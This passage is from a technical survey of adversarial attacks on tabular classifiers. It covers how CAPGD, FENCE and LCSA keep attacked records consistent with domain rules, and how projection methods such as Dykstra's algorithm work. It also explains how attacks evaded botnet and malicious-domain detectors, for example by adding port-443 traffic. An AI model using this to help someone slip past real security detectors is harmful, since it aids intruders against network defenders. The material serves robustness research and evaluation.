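CAPGD's repair, as Simonetto and colleagues define it, covers every rule of the form $f = \psi$, in which a feature $f$ stands alone on one side and $\psi$ is an expression in other features. For each such rule it sets

$$x_f \leftarrow \psi(x)$$

and leaves the inputs unchanged. By default, the implementation in TabularBench applies the repair at every iteration and once more to the final output.

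The instalment in the LCLD loan data is a typical case. Simonetto and colleagues gave its rule in 2021, with $I$ for the instalment, $L$ for the loan amount, $R$ for the rate per period and $T$ for the term:

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, $(1+R)^T$ is 1.43077, so the monthly instalment is $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 1.43077 / 0.43077 = 332.14$. Suppose a gradient step raises the loan to 10,500 and lowers the instalment to 325. The repair replaces 325 with 348.75. At a fixed rate and term, the instalment is proportional to the loan, so every extra 100 borrowed adds 3.32 to the instalment.

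The formula works only in the original units, but most neural networks receive scaled features. If loans range from 1,000 to 40,000 and the model's input runs from 0 to 1, a loan of 10,000 becomes 0.23. Putting 0.23 into the formula gives an instalment of less than one cent. The repair therefore has to convert the record back to original units, recompute the instalment, and scale the result. A tolerance of half a cent is enough for this equality, since it covers rounding to the nearest cent. For the first loan, the formula gives 332.1431 and a lender would record 332.14.

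In 2023, Simonetto and colleagues explained that they repair only equalities of this form to avoid circular violations, where fixing one rule breaks another. An inequality doesn't specify which feature to change. For example, one LCLD rule requires the number of open accounts to be at most the total number of accounts. Suppose an attack produces 12 open accounts and a total of 10, which is also the upper bound of the total. If the repair raises the total to 12, clipping lowers it back to 10, and the two corrections alternate forever. Lowering the open accounts to 10 would have satisfied both the rule and the bound. In a rule of the form $f = \psi$, the derived feature $f$ is the natural one to change, and it has only one correct value for given inputs.

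CAPGD leaves all other relations to its penalty terms and the final validity check. One of these is a rule on the loan term, which can only be 36 or 60 months in the real LCLD data, according to the TabularBench documentation. Recomputation cannot enforce this rule because it is a list of permitted values, not a formula. Recomputation also does not handle the published examples of relations in the URL data, which are inequalities and if-then rules. This is consistent with the result that removing the repair at each iteration clearly weakened CAPGD only on LCLD.

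The expression $\psi$ does not have to be smooth, because the repair only evaluates it. Simonetto and colleagues used a non-smooth rule in a defence that added binary features, each equal to 1 when exactly one of two chosen features is at or above its training average, and required attacked records to keep these features correct. The rule has no useful gradient but is easy to recompute. Even so, the defence reduced C-PGD's success rate on LCLD from 9.85% to zero.

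This may be because flipping a binary feature moves it by 1, so if $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the correctly recomputed record lies outside the ball. The 2021 equation for C-PGD projects onto the ball after the repair, which would turn the 1 into a fraction and break the rule again. To stay inside the ball, the attack would have to move both features across their averages or neither. If every pair in a group of features has such a rule, all of them must cross or none can.

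### The order of recomputation

Derived features can depend on other derived features. Suppose the model also uses the applicant's monthly income, 3,000, and the instalment's share of that income. The original share is $332.14/3000$, or 11.1%. When the loan rises to 10,500, the instalment rises to 348.75 and the share should become 11.6%. If the repair calculates the share before it updates the instalment, it uses the old instalment and wrongly gets 11.1%.

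A dependency graph shows which order is safe. It has one node for each feature and an arrow from every input to the feature derived from it. Here, arrows run from the amount, the rate and the term to the instalment, and from the instalment and the income to the share. A safe order is a topological order, in which every feature comes after all of its inputs. The attack can build one by listing the features with no incoming arrows, then repeatedly adding any feature whose inputs are all on the list. This takes time proportional to the number of features and arrows, and the attack needs to do it only once because the rules stay the same from step to step.

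The description of CAPGD's repair does not specify the order in which to apply the rules. If the graph has no cycles, running all the rules several times in any order also works. The first sweep corrects at least every derived feature that depends only on free inputs, the second corrects those that depend only on free inputs and features already corrected, and so on. This takes at most as many sweeps as there are derived features in the longest chain.

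The repair has to round features before it recomputes the ones that depend on them. If a step lengthens the term to 36.4 months, the formula gives an instalment of 329.11 for the original loan. Rounding the term back to 36 afterwards leaves that instalment about 3 too low. If the repair rounds the term first, it computes 332.14 and the record stays consistent.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, extended the idea to dependencies that no one has written down. Their attack, LCSA, first trains neural networks to predict each feature from others, and learns the dependency graph at the same time. It then passes every change along the graph in topological order:

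$$\delta_j = \nu_j + \left(\hat f_j(\tilde x_{PA_j}) - \hat f_j(x_{PA_j})\right)$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the total change to feature $j$, and $\nu_j$ is the change the attack makes to it directly. The inputs of feature $j$ have the values $x_{PA_j}$ in the original record and $\tilde x_{PA_j}$ in the attacked one. The learned prediction is $\hat f_j$. LCSA averages the term in brackets over several networks.

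This update shifts a feature by the predicted change, whereas CAPGD overwrites it with the value computed from its inputs. The difference matters for relations that hold only approximately. Suppose one feature is usually about twice another, and a record has the values 0.50 and 1.03. If the attack raises the first to 0.60, LCSA raises the second by 0.20 to 1.23. Overwriting would give 1.20 and erase the record's deviation of 0.03. For an exact rule such as the instalment formula, a genuine record has no deviation, so both methods give the same result if the learned function is accurate and $\nu_j$ is zero.

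Zhou and colleagues tested LCSA on synthetic datasets of four features with known equations, measuring the attacked records' average squared deviation from those equations. With an $L_2$ limit of 0.5, LCSA's error was between 0.08 and 0.14 on the three datasets without cycles, compared with 1.42 to 2.15 for plain PGD. CAPGD did slightly worse than PGD, with errors of 1.59 to 2.28. But CAPGD can recompute only the rules that its user supplies, so it probably ran without the equations, and the comparison is little evidence of how well recomputation works with known formulas. LCSA's error is above zero partly because it projects onto the ball after passing the changes along.

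In another test, Zhou and colleagues randomly reversed some of the arrows in the learned graph. On one dataset, robust accuracy stayed below 35% while the error rose to 9.2. Wrongly directed arrows can thus produce attacks that look successful but yield inconsistent records, and the fault shows up in robust accuracy only if the validity check includes the true equations.

### Cycles

No topological order exists if a feature depends on itself through others. The fourth synthetic dataset has such a loop. Without its noise, the equations are

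$$x_2 = 2x_1 + 0.3x_4, \qquad x_3 = \tanh(x_2), \qquad x_4 = 0.5x_3 .$$

Calculating $x_2$ requires $x_4$, which requires $x_3$, which requires $x_2$. LCSA learns only acyclic graphs, so it cannot represent all three dependencies in their true direction. Its error on this dataset was 0.64, several times higher than on the other datasets but still well below plain PGD's 2.06.

If the equations are known, repeated sweeps can solve this particular loop. Suppose a consistent record has $x_1 = 0.4$ and the attack raises it to 0.5. After one sweep through the three equations, the first is still off by 0.012 because $x_4$ changed after $x_2$ was computed. After two sweeps the error is 0.0007, and after three it is 0.00003. The error shrinks because a change in $x_2$ is multiplied by at most 0.15 each time it passes around the loop.

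When a loop enlarges changes, repeated recomputation can move values away from the solution. For example, the rules $f = 2g$ and $g = f - 1$ have the solution $f = 2$, $g = 1$, but starting from $g = 1.1$, recomputation gives $g = 1.2$, then 1.4, then 1.8. Since both rules are linear, an attack can solve them as simultaneous equations instead. Nonlinear loops may need a numerical solver, and may have several solutions or none.

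Some cycles arise only because a user has entered the same rule twice in different forms, such as $c = a + b$ and $a = c - b$, which name different derived features. Suppose $(a, b, c)$ starts at $(0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$ and the attack raises $a$ to 0.4. If the repair recomputes $c$ first, the result is $(0.4, 0.2, 0.6)$, which is valid and keeps the attack's change. If it recomputes $a$ first, the record returns to $(0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$, which undoes the change. Each equality should therefore appear only once, with the derived feature chosen deliberately.

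### Frozen, out-of-range and undefined values

As published, CAPGD's repair applies to any feature that stands alone on one side of an equality, with no stated exception for frozen features. If the derived feature is frozen and its inputs are free, recomputing it restores the equality but changes the frozen value, so the final check rejects the record.

The remedy is to solve the rule for a free feature. Suppose both the rate and the instalment are frozen, at 1% and 332.14. The loan amount can take over as the derived feature:

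$$L = I\,\frac{(1+R)^T - 1}{R\,(1+R)^T}$$

The attack now changes the term and recomputes the loan amount from it. A term of 37 months gives a loan of about 10,230, and 35 months gives about 9,768. If the term is also frozen, the amount has only one permitted value, so the attack should freeze it too. The same rearrangement helps when two rules derive the same feature. If total debt must equal both the sum of two debts and a fixed multiple of another feature, recomputing it from each rule in turn satisfies only the rule applied last. Solving one of the rules for a different feature avoids the conflict, if that feature is free to change.

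Bounds on a derived feature cause a similar problem. If the highest permitted instalment is 340, the recomputed value of 348.75 is too high, but clipping it to 340 breaks the formula, so the attack has to change an input. At the original rate and term, an instalment of 340 corresponds to a loan of 10,236.55, so the attack can clip the loan to that upper bound before recomputing the instalment. This works whenever only one input is free and the derived feature is monotonic in it. With several free inputs, a bound on the derived feature limits them jointly. For a sum, the constraint is $a + b \le h$, which separate bounds on $a$ and $b$ cannot express.

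A more general method is to make a smaller change to the inputs. If $\psi$ is continuous and its original value lies strictly inside the bounds, a small enough change keeps it there. The attack can halve the change and recompute $\psi$ until the result is within the bounds. This method fails if the derived feature starts exactly on a bound and the attack is pushing it outwards. It can also fail for integer inputs, which cannot change by less than 1.

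Some formulas are undefined for certain inputs. Average bytes per packet requires division by zero when there are no packets, and the instalment formula gives 0/0 at a rate of zero. TabularBench has division and logarithm operators that return a fallback value in these cases. The fallback should match the convention in the original data, or the repair will write a value that no real record contains. For an interest-free loan, a constant fallback such as zero would be wrong, because the correct instalment is the amount divided by the term, which is 277.78 in the example.

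### Recomputation compared with projection

Recomputation usually moves a record farther than projection does, by an amount that depends on the rule. For $c = a + b$ and the record $(0.3, 0.2, 0.8)$, recomputation gives $(0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$, a move of 0.3. The $L_2$ projection gives $(0.4, 0.3, 0.7)$, a move of $0.1\sqrt{3} \approx 0.173$.

The gap widens with the number of inputs. Suppose $c$ is the sum of $k$ features and exceeds that sum by $r$. Recomputation moves the record by $|r|$. The projection minimises the sum of the squared changes, subject to removing the whole discrepancy, and the minimum occurs when all $k + 1$ features change by the same amount, $|r|/(k+1)$. The length of that move is

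$$\sqrt{(k+1)\left(\frac{r}{k+1}\right)^2} = \frac{|r|}{\sqrt{k+1}},$$

so recomputation moves the record $\sqrt{k+1}$ times as far. For a total of eight features, the ratio is 3. Frozen inputs do not count towards $k$, because the projection cannot move them. If all inputs are frozen, the two operators coincide.

For a smooth formula and a small violation, the ratio is approximately $\sqrt{1 + \|\nabla\psi\|^2}$, where $\nabla\psi$ contains the slopes of $\psi$ with respect to its free inputs. These slopes, and therefore the ratio, depend on the features' units. In the loan example, with the rate and term fixed, the instalment rises by 0.033 for each unit of loan. When both features are measured in money, the ratio is practically 1, because changing the loan barely changes the instalment. But loans between 1,000 and 40,000 have instalments between 33.21 and 1,328.57. If both features are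 scaled from 0 to 1 over these ranges, the slope becomes 1 and the ratio becomes $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

Under the $L_1$ norm, recomputation and the $L_2$ projection both move the record $(0.3, 0.2, 0.8)$ by 0.3, and no valid point is nearer. Recomputation is an $L_1$ projection for a sum, and for any linear rule in which no input has a coefficient larger than 1 in absolute value. The two methods differ more under the $L_\infty$ norm than under $L_2$. The largest single change is 0.3 for recomputation and 0.1 for the $L_2$ projection, a ratio of $k + 1$.

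A shorter move is not always better for an attack. Suppose the original record is $(0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$ and the attack raises $a$ to 0.6. Recomputation gives $(0.6, 0.2, 0.8)$, which preserves the whole change to $a$. The projection gives $(0.5, 0.1, 0.6)$, which cancels a third of that change and also lowers $b$, which the attack had not changed. But recomputation uses more of $\varepsilon$, because its result lies 0.42 from the original, compared with 0.24 for the projection. If the attack raises only $c$, from 0.5 to 0.8, recomputation cancels the step, whereas the projection keeps two thirds of it and raises $a$ and $b$ to match.

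Both operators return records that satisfy the rule, so both can represent real cases. Recomputation has the practical advantage of copying what a deployed system does with the features a user submits, so the attack can treat only those features as free variables.

### Building consistency into the step

CAPGD moves all the free features and then corrects the derived ones. The earlier *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) moves one feature at a time and immediately updates everything that depends on it. Chernikova and Oprea built it to attack two security classifiers, one that detects botnet traffic in the CTU-13 data and one that detects malicious internet domains.

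FENCE groups dependent features into families. The features of one family have to change together, while different families can change independently. Each family has a representative, which the attack moves first. In the botnet data, all the traffic statistics for one network port form a family, and the representative is the number of packets sent. An iteration has these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the attack's objective for all features that the attacker can change.
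2. Select the feature with the largest gradient.
3. If it belongs to no family, move it by an ordinary gradient step and project the record onto the $L_2$ ball.
4. If it belongs to a family, move the representative by its own gradient times the step size, then update the other members of the family.
5. If the record is now beyond the distance limit, halve the representative's move and try again.
6. Stop if the model classifies the record as benign. Otherwise start the next iteration.

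The halving in step 5 keeps the record inside the ball after its features are recomputed. FENCE measures the distance after updating the whole family, so it accepts a move only if the total change, including the recomputed features, is within the limit. If the distance grows steadily with the move and the first attempt is too long, the accepted move is at least half the longest possible one. The printed pseudocode applies the halved move on top of the rejected one, so an implementation based on it needs to restore the previous record before each new attempt.

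Step 4 can move a feature in the wrong direction because the feature with the largest gradient selects the family, but the representative's gradient determines the move. If raising an average would help the attack but the representative's gradient points downwards, the update may lower the average.

Four types of rule update the rest of a family:

| Rule | Relation | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Range | $x_i$ lies between $a$ and $b$ | Clip $x_i$ to the interval |
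| Ratio | $x_i$ lies between $a\,x_j$ and $b\,x_j$ | Take a gradient step on $x_i$, then clip it to the interval for the current $x_j$ |
| NonLin | $x_i = x_j / x_k$ | Take a gradient step on $x_j$, keep $x_k$ fixed and recompute $x_i$ |
| Stat | The average lies between the minimum and the maximum | Recompute the average from the total and the count, and extend the minimum or maximum if a new value lies outside them |

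The NonLin rule recomputes a derived feature from its inputs, as CAPGD does. The Ratio rule goes beyond recomputation by repairing an inequality between two features. For example, with a cap of 1,500 bytes per packet, FENCE first sets the number of packets, say 87, and then clips the bytes to at most 130,500. The family's fixed order determines which feature is adjusted, so the corrections cannot become circular.

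The Stat rule uses information that the feature vector does not contain. Suppose a port has had three connections of 100, 200 and 300 bytes. The record stores the total of 600, the minimum of 100 and the maximum of 300. If an attacker adds a connection of 500 bytes, the total becomes 1,100, the average 275 and the maximum 500. The total and the count alone do not determine the new maximum, but FENCE can update it because the attack sets the size of the new connection.

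### What FENCE achieved

On the botnet data, Chernikova and Oprea attacked two classifiers. The first used the 756 features of CTU-13, which are traffic statistics for each port over one-minute windows. The neural network correctly classified 397 of the 407 botnet records in the test set. FENCE changed the decision for 99% of these at an $L_2$ distance of 16, while two random baselines performed poorly. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the classifier ranks every botnet record above every harmless one and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.98 before the attack. It fell to 0.93 at distance 8 and 0.77 at distance 10, then abruptly to 0.12 at distance 12, where the classifier mostly ranked the attacked botnet records as more harmless than genuine harmless traffic.

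In one successful example, the attacker only had to open 12 more connections on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. The log entry for the added traffic records 87 packets of 1,292 bytes, within the 1,500-byte limit, and a duration of 432 seconds. The attack only adds traffic, so the botnet's existing activity continues.

The second classifier classified single connections from the raw logs. The attacker could change only the bytes sent, the packets sent and the duration. At distance 2, FENCE succeeded on 100% of the records, compared with 73% for a baseline that picked features at random and drew the size of each change from a normal distribution. The baseline's high success rate suggests that this classifier was easy to evade. The classifier was also much less accurate before the attack, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed detections and false alarms) of 0.70,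 compared with 0.97 for the first.

FENCE reached 99% on port statistics, whereas CAPGD fooled none of five networks on CTU-13 in 2024. The networks and distance limits differ, so these results do not show that FENCE is the stronger attack. At distances above 12, FENCE changed the features of only one port on average. A port has about 25 changeable features, and if each ran from 0 to 1, changing all of them by the full range would produce a distance of only about 5. FENCE's distances are therefore almost certainly on a different scale from CAPGD's limit of 0.5.

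The effect of consistency is easier to see with the domain classifier, because Chernikova and Oprea ran several attacks on the same 412 malicious domains. The classifier has 89 features, and the attacker can change 31 of them. At distance 20, FENCE succeeded on 98.3% of the domains. Choosing the features at random lowered this to 91.7%, and also choosing the size of the changes at random lowered it to 57%. A second version of FENCE, which also tries to keep the change small, reached 79%.

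They compared these figures with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method from image research that searches for the smallest change producing the desired label. It fooled the classifier in 98% of cases but ignored the dependencies between features. In one of its outputs, a single computer had made 233.56 connections to a domain, yet the average number of connections per computer was 59.94. With one computer, the two numbers have to be equal. The paper's table gives 233.56 as the correct average, which restores the relation but leaves a fractional number of connections, so rounding is still needed.

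Chernikova and Oprea then applied their update rules to the final outputs of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Only 2 of the 412 records were still misclassified (about 0.5%, though the paper prints 0.005%), so much of the original attack's success evidently depended on impossible combinations of features. However, the test is severe because the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest sufficient change. Its outputs therefore tend to lie just across the decision boundary, where almost any correction can bring them back. An attack that continued past the boundary would leave more room for a repair at the end.

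A consistent record can still be impractical for an attacker. One of FENCE's successful examples multiplied the bytes received and sent by about 1,350 each, which kept their ratio at 16.15. It also raised the domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616, so an attacker would have to register the domain and wait. Chernikova and Oprea suggest freezing this feature if the delay is unacceptable.

### The cost of hand-written rules

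For each new application, a FENCE user has to define the attack's objective, the families and their representatives, the update function for each family, and the conversion of the finished feature vector back into raw data. Chernikova and Oprea point out that the four update rules are reusable, and used them for both classifiers, but the user still has to combine them. The botnet version, for example, has its own procedure that adds connections to a port, adjusts the bytes and the duration, and then updates the minimum and maximum of each.

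Simonetto and colleagues criticised this in 2021 because they found the published code too closely tied to botnet traffic to be reused in other domains. They designed their constraint grammar so that a user only has to state the rules, and CAPGD can then derive its repair from any equality of the right form. This is clearly less work for the loan data, where the instalment follows from three other columns. For traffic statistics, however, the hand-written procedure can determine the new maximum after an attacker opens another connection, whereas a rule such as "the minimum is at most the maximum" can only reject an impossible record.

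## Projecting onto linear constraint sets

Unlike recomputation, projection can enforce an inequality, such as the rule that a borrower's open accounts must not exceed the total number of accounts. It does this by making the smallest possible correction to the record as a whole. For linear rules, in which every feature appears only multiplied by a constant, that correction usually takes little computation.

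### One inequality

A linear inequality has the form $a^\top z \le b$, where the vector $a$ holds one coefficient per feature. The records that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A point $x$ that already satisfies the rule is its own projection. From any other point, the shortest path to the boundary under the $L_2$ norm runs at right angles to it, along $a$. The projection is therefore $x - ta$ for some number $t$, and it lies on the boundary when $a^\top(x - ta) = b$. Solving for $t$ gives $(a^\top x - b)/\|a\|^2$, so one formula covers both cases:

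$$\Pi(x) = x - \frac{\max(0,\; a^\top x - b)}{\|a\|^2}\, a$$

Suppose an attack produces a record with 12 open accounts and 10 total accounts. The rule "open minus total is at most 0" has $a = (1, -1)$ and $\|a\|^2 = 2$, and the record exceeds the limit by 2. The projection subtracts 1 from the open accounts and adds 1 to the total, so both become 11.

The $L_\infty$ projection can move every feature in the rule by the same amount, the violation divided by the sum of the absolute coefficients. The $L_1$ projection can put the whole correction on the feature with the largest absolute coefficient.

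### Several equalities and frozen features

When several equalities share features, correcting one can break another. An attack can avoid this by collecting them in a matrix equation $Az = b$, with one row per rule, and correcting them together. The projection minimises $\frac{1}{2}\|z - x\|^2$ subject to $Az = b$. Adding the term $\lambda^\top(Az - b)$, with one multiplier in $\lambda$ for each rule, and setting the derivative to zero gives $z = x - A^\top\lambda$. Substituting this into $Az = b$ gives $AA^\top\lambda = Ax - b$, and therefore

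$$\Pi(x) = x - A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}(Ax - b).$$

For example, suppose $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$ and $x_5 = x_3 + x_4$, and the original record is $(0.30, 0.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.60)$. The attack raises $x_1$ to 0.38, which breaks only the first rule, by 0.08. The multipliers are 0.03 and 0.01, and the projection is $(0.35, 0.17, 0.52, 0.09, 0.61)$. The second multiplier is nonzero because raising $x_3$ to repair the first rule would otherwise break the second.

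If two rows of $A$ encode the same constraint, $AA^\top$ has no inverse. The attack can delete the duplicate row or use a pseudo-inverse, and both give the same projection.

Frozen features need separate treatment. Suppose $c = a + b$, the record is $(0.3, 0.2, 0.8)$ and $a$ is frozen. Projecting as if all three features were free gives $(0.4, 0.3, 0.7)$, and resetting $a$ to 0.3 then breaks the rule again. The correct method is to move the frozen features to the right-hand side, where they act as constants:

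$$A_{\text{free}}\, z_{\text{free}} = b - A_{\text{frozen}}\, x_{\text{frozen}}$$

The projection now uses only the columns of $A$ that belong to free features. In the example, it divides the 0.3 discrepancy between $b$ and $c$ and returns $(0.3, 0.35, 0.65)$. A rule whose features are all frozen becomes a row of zeros, which the attack can delete because the original record satisfies the rule. If a rule has exactly one free feature, the projection restores that feature's original value.

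The same features are usually frozen in every record of a dataset, so the attack can prepare $A_{\text{free}}$ once and update only the right-hand side for each record.

Freezing features can also make a nonlinear rule linear. With the rate and term fixed, the instalment is proportional to the loan amount, so the affine formula applies to the loan data as well.

### Shares that must sum to one

Some features are shares of a whole, such as the fractions of a borrower's debt that come from a mortgage, credit cards and a car loan. These shares must add up to 1, and none may be negative. The set of vectors that meet both conditions is the probability simplex.

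Suppose a step produces $(0.7, 0.5, -0.1)$, which adds up to 1.1. Projecting onto the equality alone subtracts 0.033 from each share and leaves the third negative. Clipping it to zero then makes the sum 1.133. The exact projection shifts all shares by one common amount $\lambda$ and sets those that would be negative to zero:

$$z_i = \max(x_i + \lambda,\; 0)$$

*Projection onto the probability simplex* (2013) gives a short algorithm for finding $\lambda$:

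1. Sort the $D$ shares from largest to smallest and call them $u_1, \dots, u_D$.
2. Find the largest $j$ for which $u_j + \frac{1}{j}\left(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{j} u_i\right)$ is positive, and call it $\rho$.
3. Set $\lambda = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{\rho} u_i\right)$.

In the example, the expression in line 2 is 1 for the largest share, 0.4 for the next and −0.133 for the smallest. Two shares therefore stay positive, $\lambda$ is −0.1, and the projection is $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$. Sorting dominates the running time, which grows as $D \log D$. The algorithm finds the exact projection without iterating. If one share is frozen at 0.2, the attack projects the others so that they sum to 0.8 instead of 1.

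The algorithm also suits one-hot columns in an attack that rounds only at the end. During the run, it keeps the fractional columns non-negative and makes them sum to 1. The attack then selects the column with the largest value.

### Several inequalities

With several inequalities there is no single formula, because the answer depends on which rules hold with equality at the nearest valid point. The general problem is a quadratic program:

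$$\min_z \tfrac{1}{2}\|z - x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Gz \le h, \quad Az = b$$

Yang, Gu and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks*, state the conditions that identify its solution. In the notation used here, they are that $z$ satisfies all the rules and that

$$z = x - G^\top\lambda - A^\top\mu, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_i\,(Gz - h)_i = 0 \text{ for every } i.$$

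The last condition means that an inequality contributes to the correction only if it is active, that is, if it holds with equality at $z$. If the active inequalities were known, an attack could treat them as equalities and use the affine formula. But 360 inequalities, the number of relations in CTU-13, have $2^{360} > 10^{108}$ possible combinations, so an algorithm has to find the right one without trying them all.

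### Alternating projections and Dykstra's algorithm

The simplest approach is to project onto one rule after another and repeat until all hold. If every rule is an equality, these alternating projections converge to the nearest valid point. *On the finitary content of Dykstra's cyclic projections algorithm* (2023) notes that for general convex sets, the method may end at a valid point that is not the nearest.

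Alternating projections can stop at a valid point that is not the nearest one, even with only two features. Let the rules be $v \le 0$ and $u + v \le 0$, and let the attack produce $(u, v) = (2, 1)$. Projecting onto the rule for $v$ gives $(2, 0)$. The sum is now 2, so projecting onto the rule for the sum subtracts 1 from each feature and gives $(1, -1)$. Both rules now hold, so the method stops, at a distance of 2.24 from the starting point. The nearest valid point is $(0.5, -0.5)$, at a distance of 2.12. The first projection lowered $v$ unnecessarily, because the correction for the sum pushes $v$ below zero anyway, but alternating projections never undo an earlier correction.

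Dykstra's algorithm stores the last correction made for each rule, adds it back before projecting onto that rule again, and then stores the new correction. The corrections start at zero.

| Round | Rule | Point before projecting | Projection | Stored correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $v \le 0$ | $(2, 1)$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| 1 | $u + v \le 0$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| 2 | $v \le 0$ | $(1, -1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
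| 2 | $u + v \le 0$ | $(1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1)$ | $(0.5, -0.5)$ | $(1.5, 1.5)$ |

In round 2, adding $(0, 1)$ back gives a point that already satisfies $v \le 0$, so the correction for that rule becomes zero. The correction for the sum then starts again from $(2, 1)$ and reaches the nearest valid point, which a third round leaves unchanged.

*Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) explains why this works. In Dykstra's algorithm, the current point always equals the starting point minus the stored corrections, and each step improves one correction while holding the others fixed. For linear inequalities, each correction is a multiple of the rule's coefficient vector, so the attack stores only one number per rule. These numbers converge to the multipliers $\lambda$ of the quadratic program, which are 0 and 1.5 in the example.

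Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues (2020), in *On Dykstra's algorithm*, give conditions under which the algorithm finishes in finitely many steps, but also show that it can stall for an arbitrarily long time. Suppose the bounds are $u \le 0$ and $v \le 0$, the features must satisfy $u + v = -0.02$, and the attack again produces $(2, 1)$. Clipping to the bounds gives $(0, 0)$, and projecting onto the equality gives $(-0.01, -0.01)$. The stored correction for the bounds is now $(2, 1)$ and shrinks by only 0.01 per feature in each further round. The first 101 rounds therefore all end at $(-0.01, -0.01)$, although the nearest valid point is $(0, -0.02)$. An attack that stops as soon as the point no longer moves would return the stalled point. The error is harmless here because that point is valid and almost as close to $(2, 1)$.

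A general quadratic programming solver handles all the rules at once and can check the optimality conditions before it stops, so it does not stop early when progress stalls. It needs more computation per iteration than either projection method. When there are only a few rules, Dykstra's algorithm is easier to write and usually fast enough. Alternating projections are adequate if all the rules are equalities, or if any valid point near the attacked record is acceptable.

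### The cost for a dataset the size of CTU-13

*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) reports measured projection times for problems both smaller and larger than CTU-13. Its method, Πnet, adds a variable for each inequality and sets it equal to the inequality's left-hand side. This turns the rules into equalities and bounds. The affine formula projects onto the equalities, and clipping projects onto the bounds. Πnet combines the two operations using the iterative Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which converges to the nearest valid point. After finitely many iterations, the result satisfies the equalities but satisfies the inequalities only approximately.

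The table compares Πnet's median times with those of OSQP, a standard solver for quadratic programs, and JAXopt, which runs a version of OSQP on a graphics processor. The smaller problems have 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. The larger ones have 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities.

| Method | Small, one problem | Small, 1,024 problems | Large, one problem | Large, 1,024 problems |
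|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSQP | 1.9 ms | 1.9 s | 666 ms | 681 s |
| OSQP, reusing earlier calculations | 0.6 ms | 0.6 s | 60 ms | 62 s |
| JAXopt | 14.2 ms | 0.16 s | 63 ms | 21.5 s |
| Πnet | 5.5 ms | 0.013 s | 6.3 ms | 0.28 s |

OSQP minimised a quadratic objective similar in form to a squared distance. The times for JAXopt and Πnet include running a small neural network as well as projecting its output. OSQP can reuse calculations when only the right-hand side of the rules changes, as in an attack that freezes the same features in every record.

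CTU-13 has 432 free features and 360 relations, plus bounds. CAPGD takes ten steps from each of two starting points, so attacking the roughly 400 botnet records in the test set would take about 8,000 projections. At the speeds in the table, OSQP with reuse would need between 5 seconds and 8 minutes, and Πnet between 0.3 and 6 seconds. CAPGD took 4 to 9 seconds per network on CTU-13, though on different hardware. These estimates suggest computing time is not a serious obstacle to projecting at every step.

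The projection could take even less computation in practice, because many traffic rules concern a single network port. If the rules for one port share no features with those for another, the 360 relations split into small separate problems. A feature pair that appears in only one inequality and is not near its bounds can be projected with the half-space formula alone.

### How scaling changes the nearest point

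The nearest feasible point depends on the units of the features. Suppose each packet can carry at most 1,500 bytes, written as $\text{bytes} - 1500 \cdot \text{packets} \le 0$, and a record has 87 packets and 140,000 bytes. The record exceeds its limit of 130,500 bytes by 9,500. In raw units, the projection lowers the bytes by 0.004 and raises the packets by 6.33. Almost the entire correction falls on the packets because adding one packet moves the record the same distance as removing one byte but raises the limit by 1,500 bytes.

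Suppose the model instead receives features scaled from 0 to 1, with bytes ranging up to 1,500,000 and packets up to 1,000. Both features now have the same coefficient in absolute value and share the correction equally on the new scale. The projection gives 135,250 bytes and 90.17 packets. In general, if feature $i$ has the range $R_i$, the projection in scaled units changes the raw value to

$$z_i = x_i - \frac{R_i^2\, a_i}{\sum_j R_j^2\, a_j^2}\,\max(0,\; a^\top x - b),$$

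so features with wide ranges absorb more of the correction. Dividing by standard deviations instead of ranges would select another point again. An attack should project in the units in which it measures $\varepsilon$, because otherwise the projection minimises a distance that the perturbation limit does not use.

The packet count must also be a whole number. Rounding 90.17 down to 90 would lower the limit to 135,000 bytes and break the rule, while rounding up to 91 keeps the record valid.

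### Clipping one feature at a time

*How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi et al., 2024) introduces a repair that takes less computation, designed for generative models, which are networks that learn to produce synthetic records resembling real ones. Its constraint layer processes the features in an order chosen by the user. For each feature, the layer calculates a lower and an upper bound from the values it has already set, then clips the feature to that range.

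Clipping in order can fail unless the layer first derives the bounds that the constraints imply. The earlier record has 12 open accounts and a total of 10. Suppose the total can be at most 10. If the layer clips the open accounts first and has no upper bound for them, it keeps 12, and no permitted total is large enough. The layer prevents this by eliminating variables before clipping. It combines "open is at most total" with "total is at most 10", which cancels the total and gives "open is at most 10". It then lowers the open accounts to 10 and keeps the total at 10.

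In general, elimination starts with the last feature in the order. It pairs every rule that bounds this feature from below with every rule that bounds it from above, scales each pair so that the feature cancels when the two rules are added, and keeps the sum as a rule for the earlier features. Repeating this for each feature ensures that the values chosen for earlier features always leave a permitted value for later ones.

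In the worst case, the number of rules grows exponentially. Eliminating a feature with ten lower and ten upper bounds produces 100 combined rules. If half of those bound the next feature from below and half from above, eliminating that feature produces 2,500. Stoian and colleagues saw no exponential growth on six datasets with 4 to 31 rules each, but they did not test CTU-13, which has 360 rules.

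The layer's output is optimal in the sense that no other valid record is at least as close to the input in every feature, which is a weaker condition than a projection satisfies. Many records can meet this condition, and the order in which the layer sets the features determines which one it returns. In the example with $v \le 0$ and $u + v \le 0$, setting $v$ first turns $(2, 1)$ into $(0, 0)$. Setting $u$ first keeps $u = 2$ and forces $v$ down to −2.

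| Repair of $(2, 1)$ | Result | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
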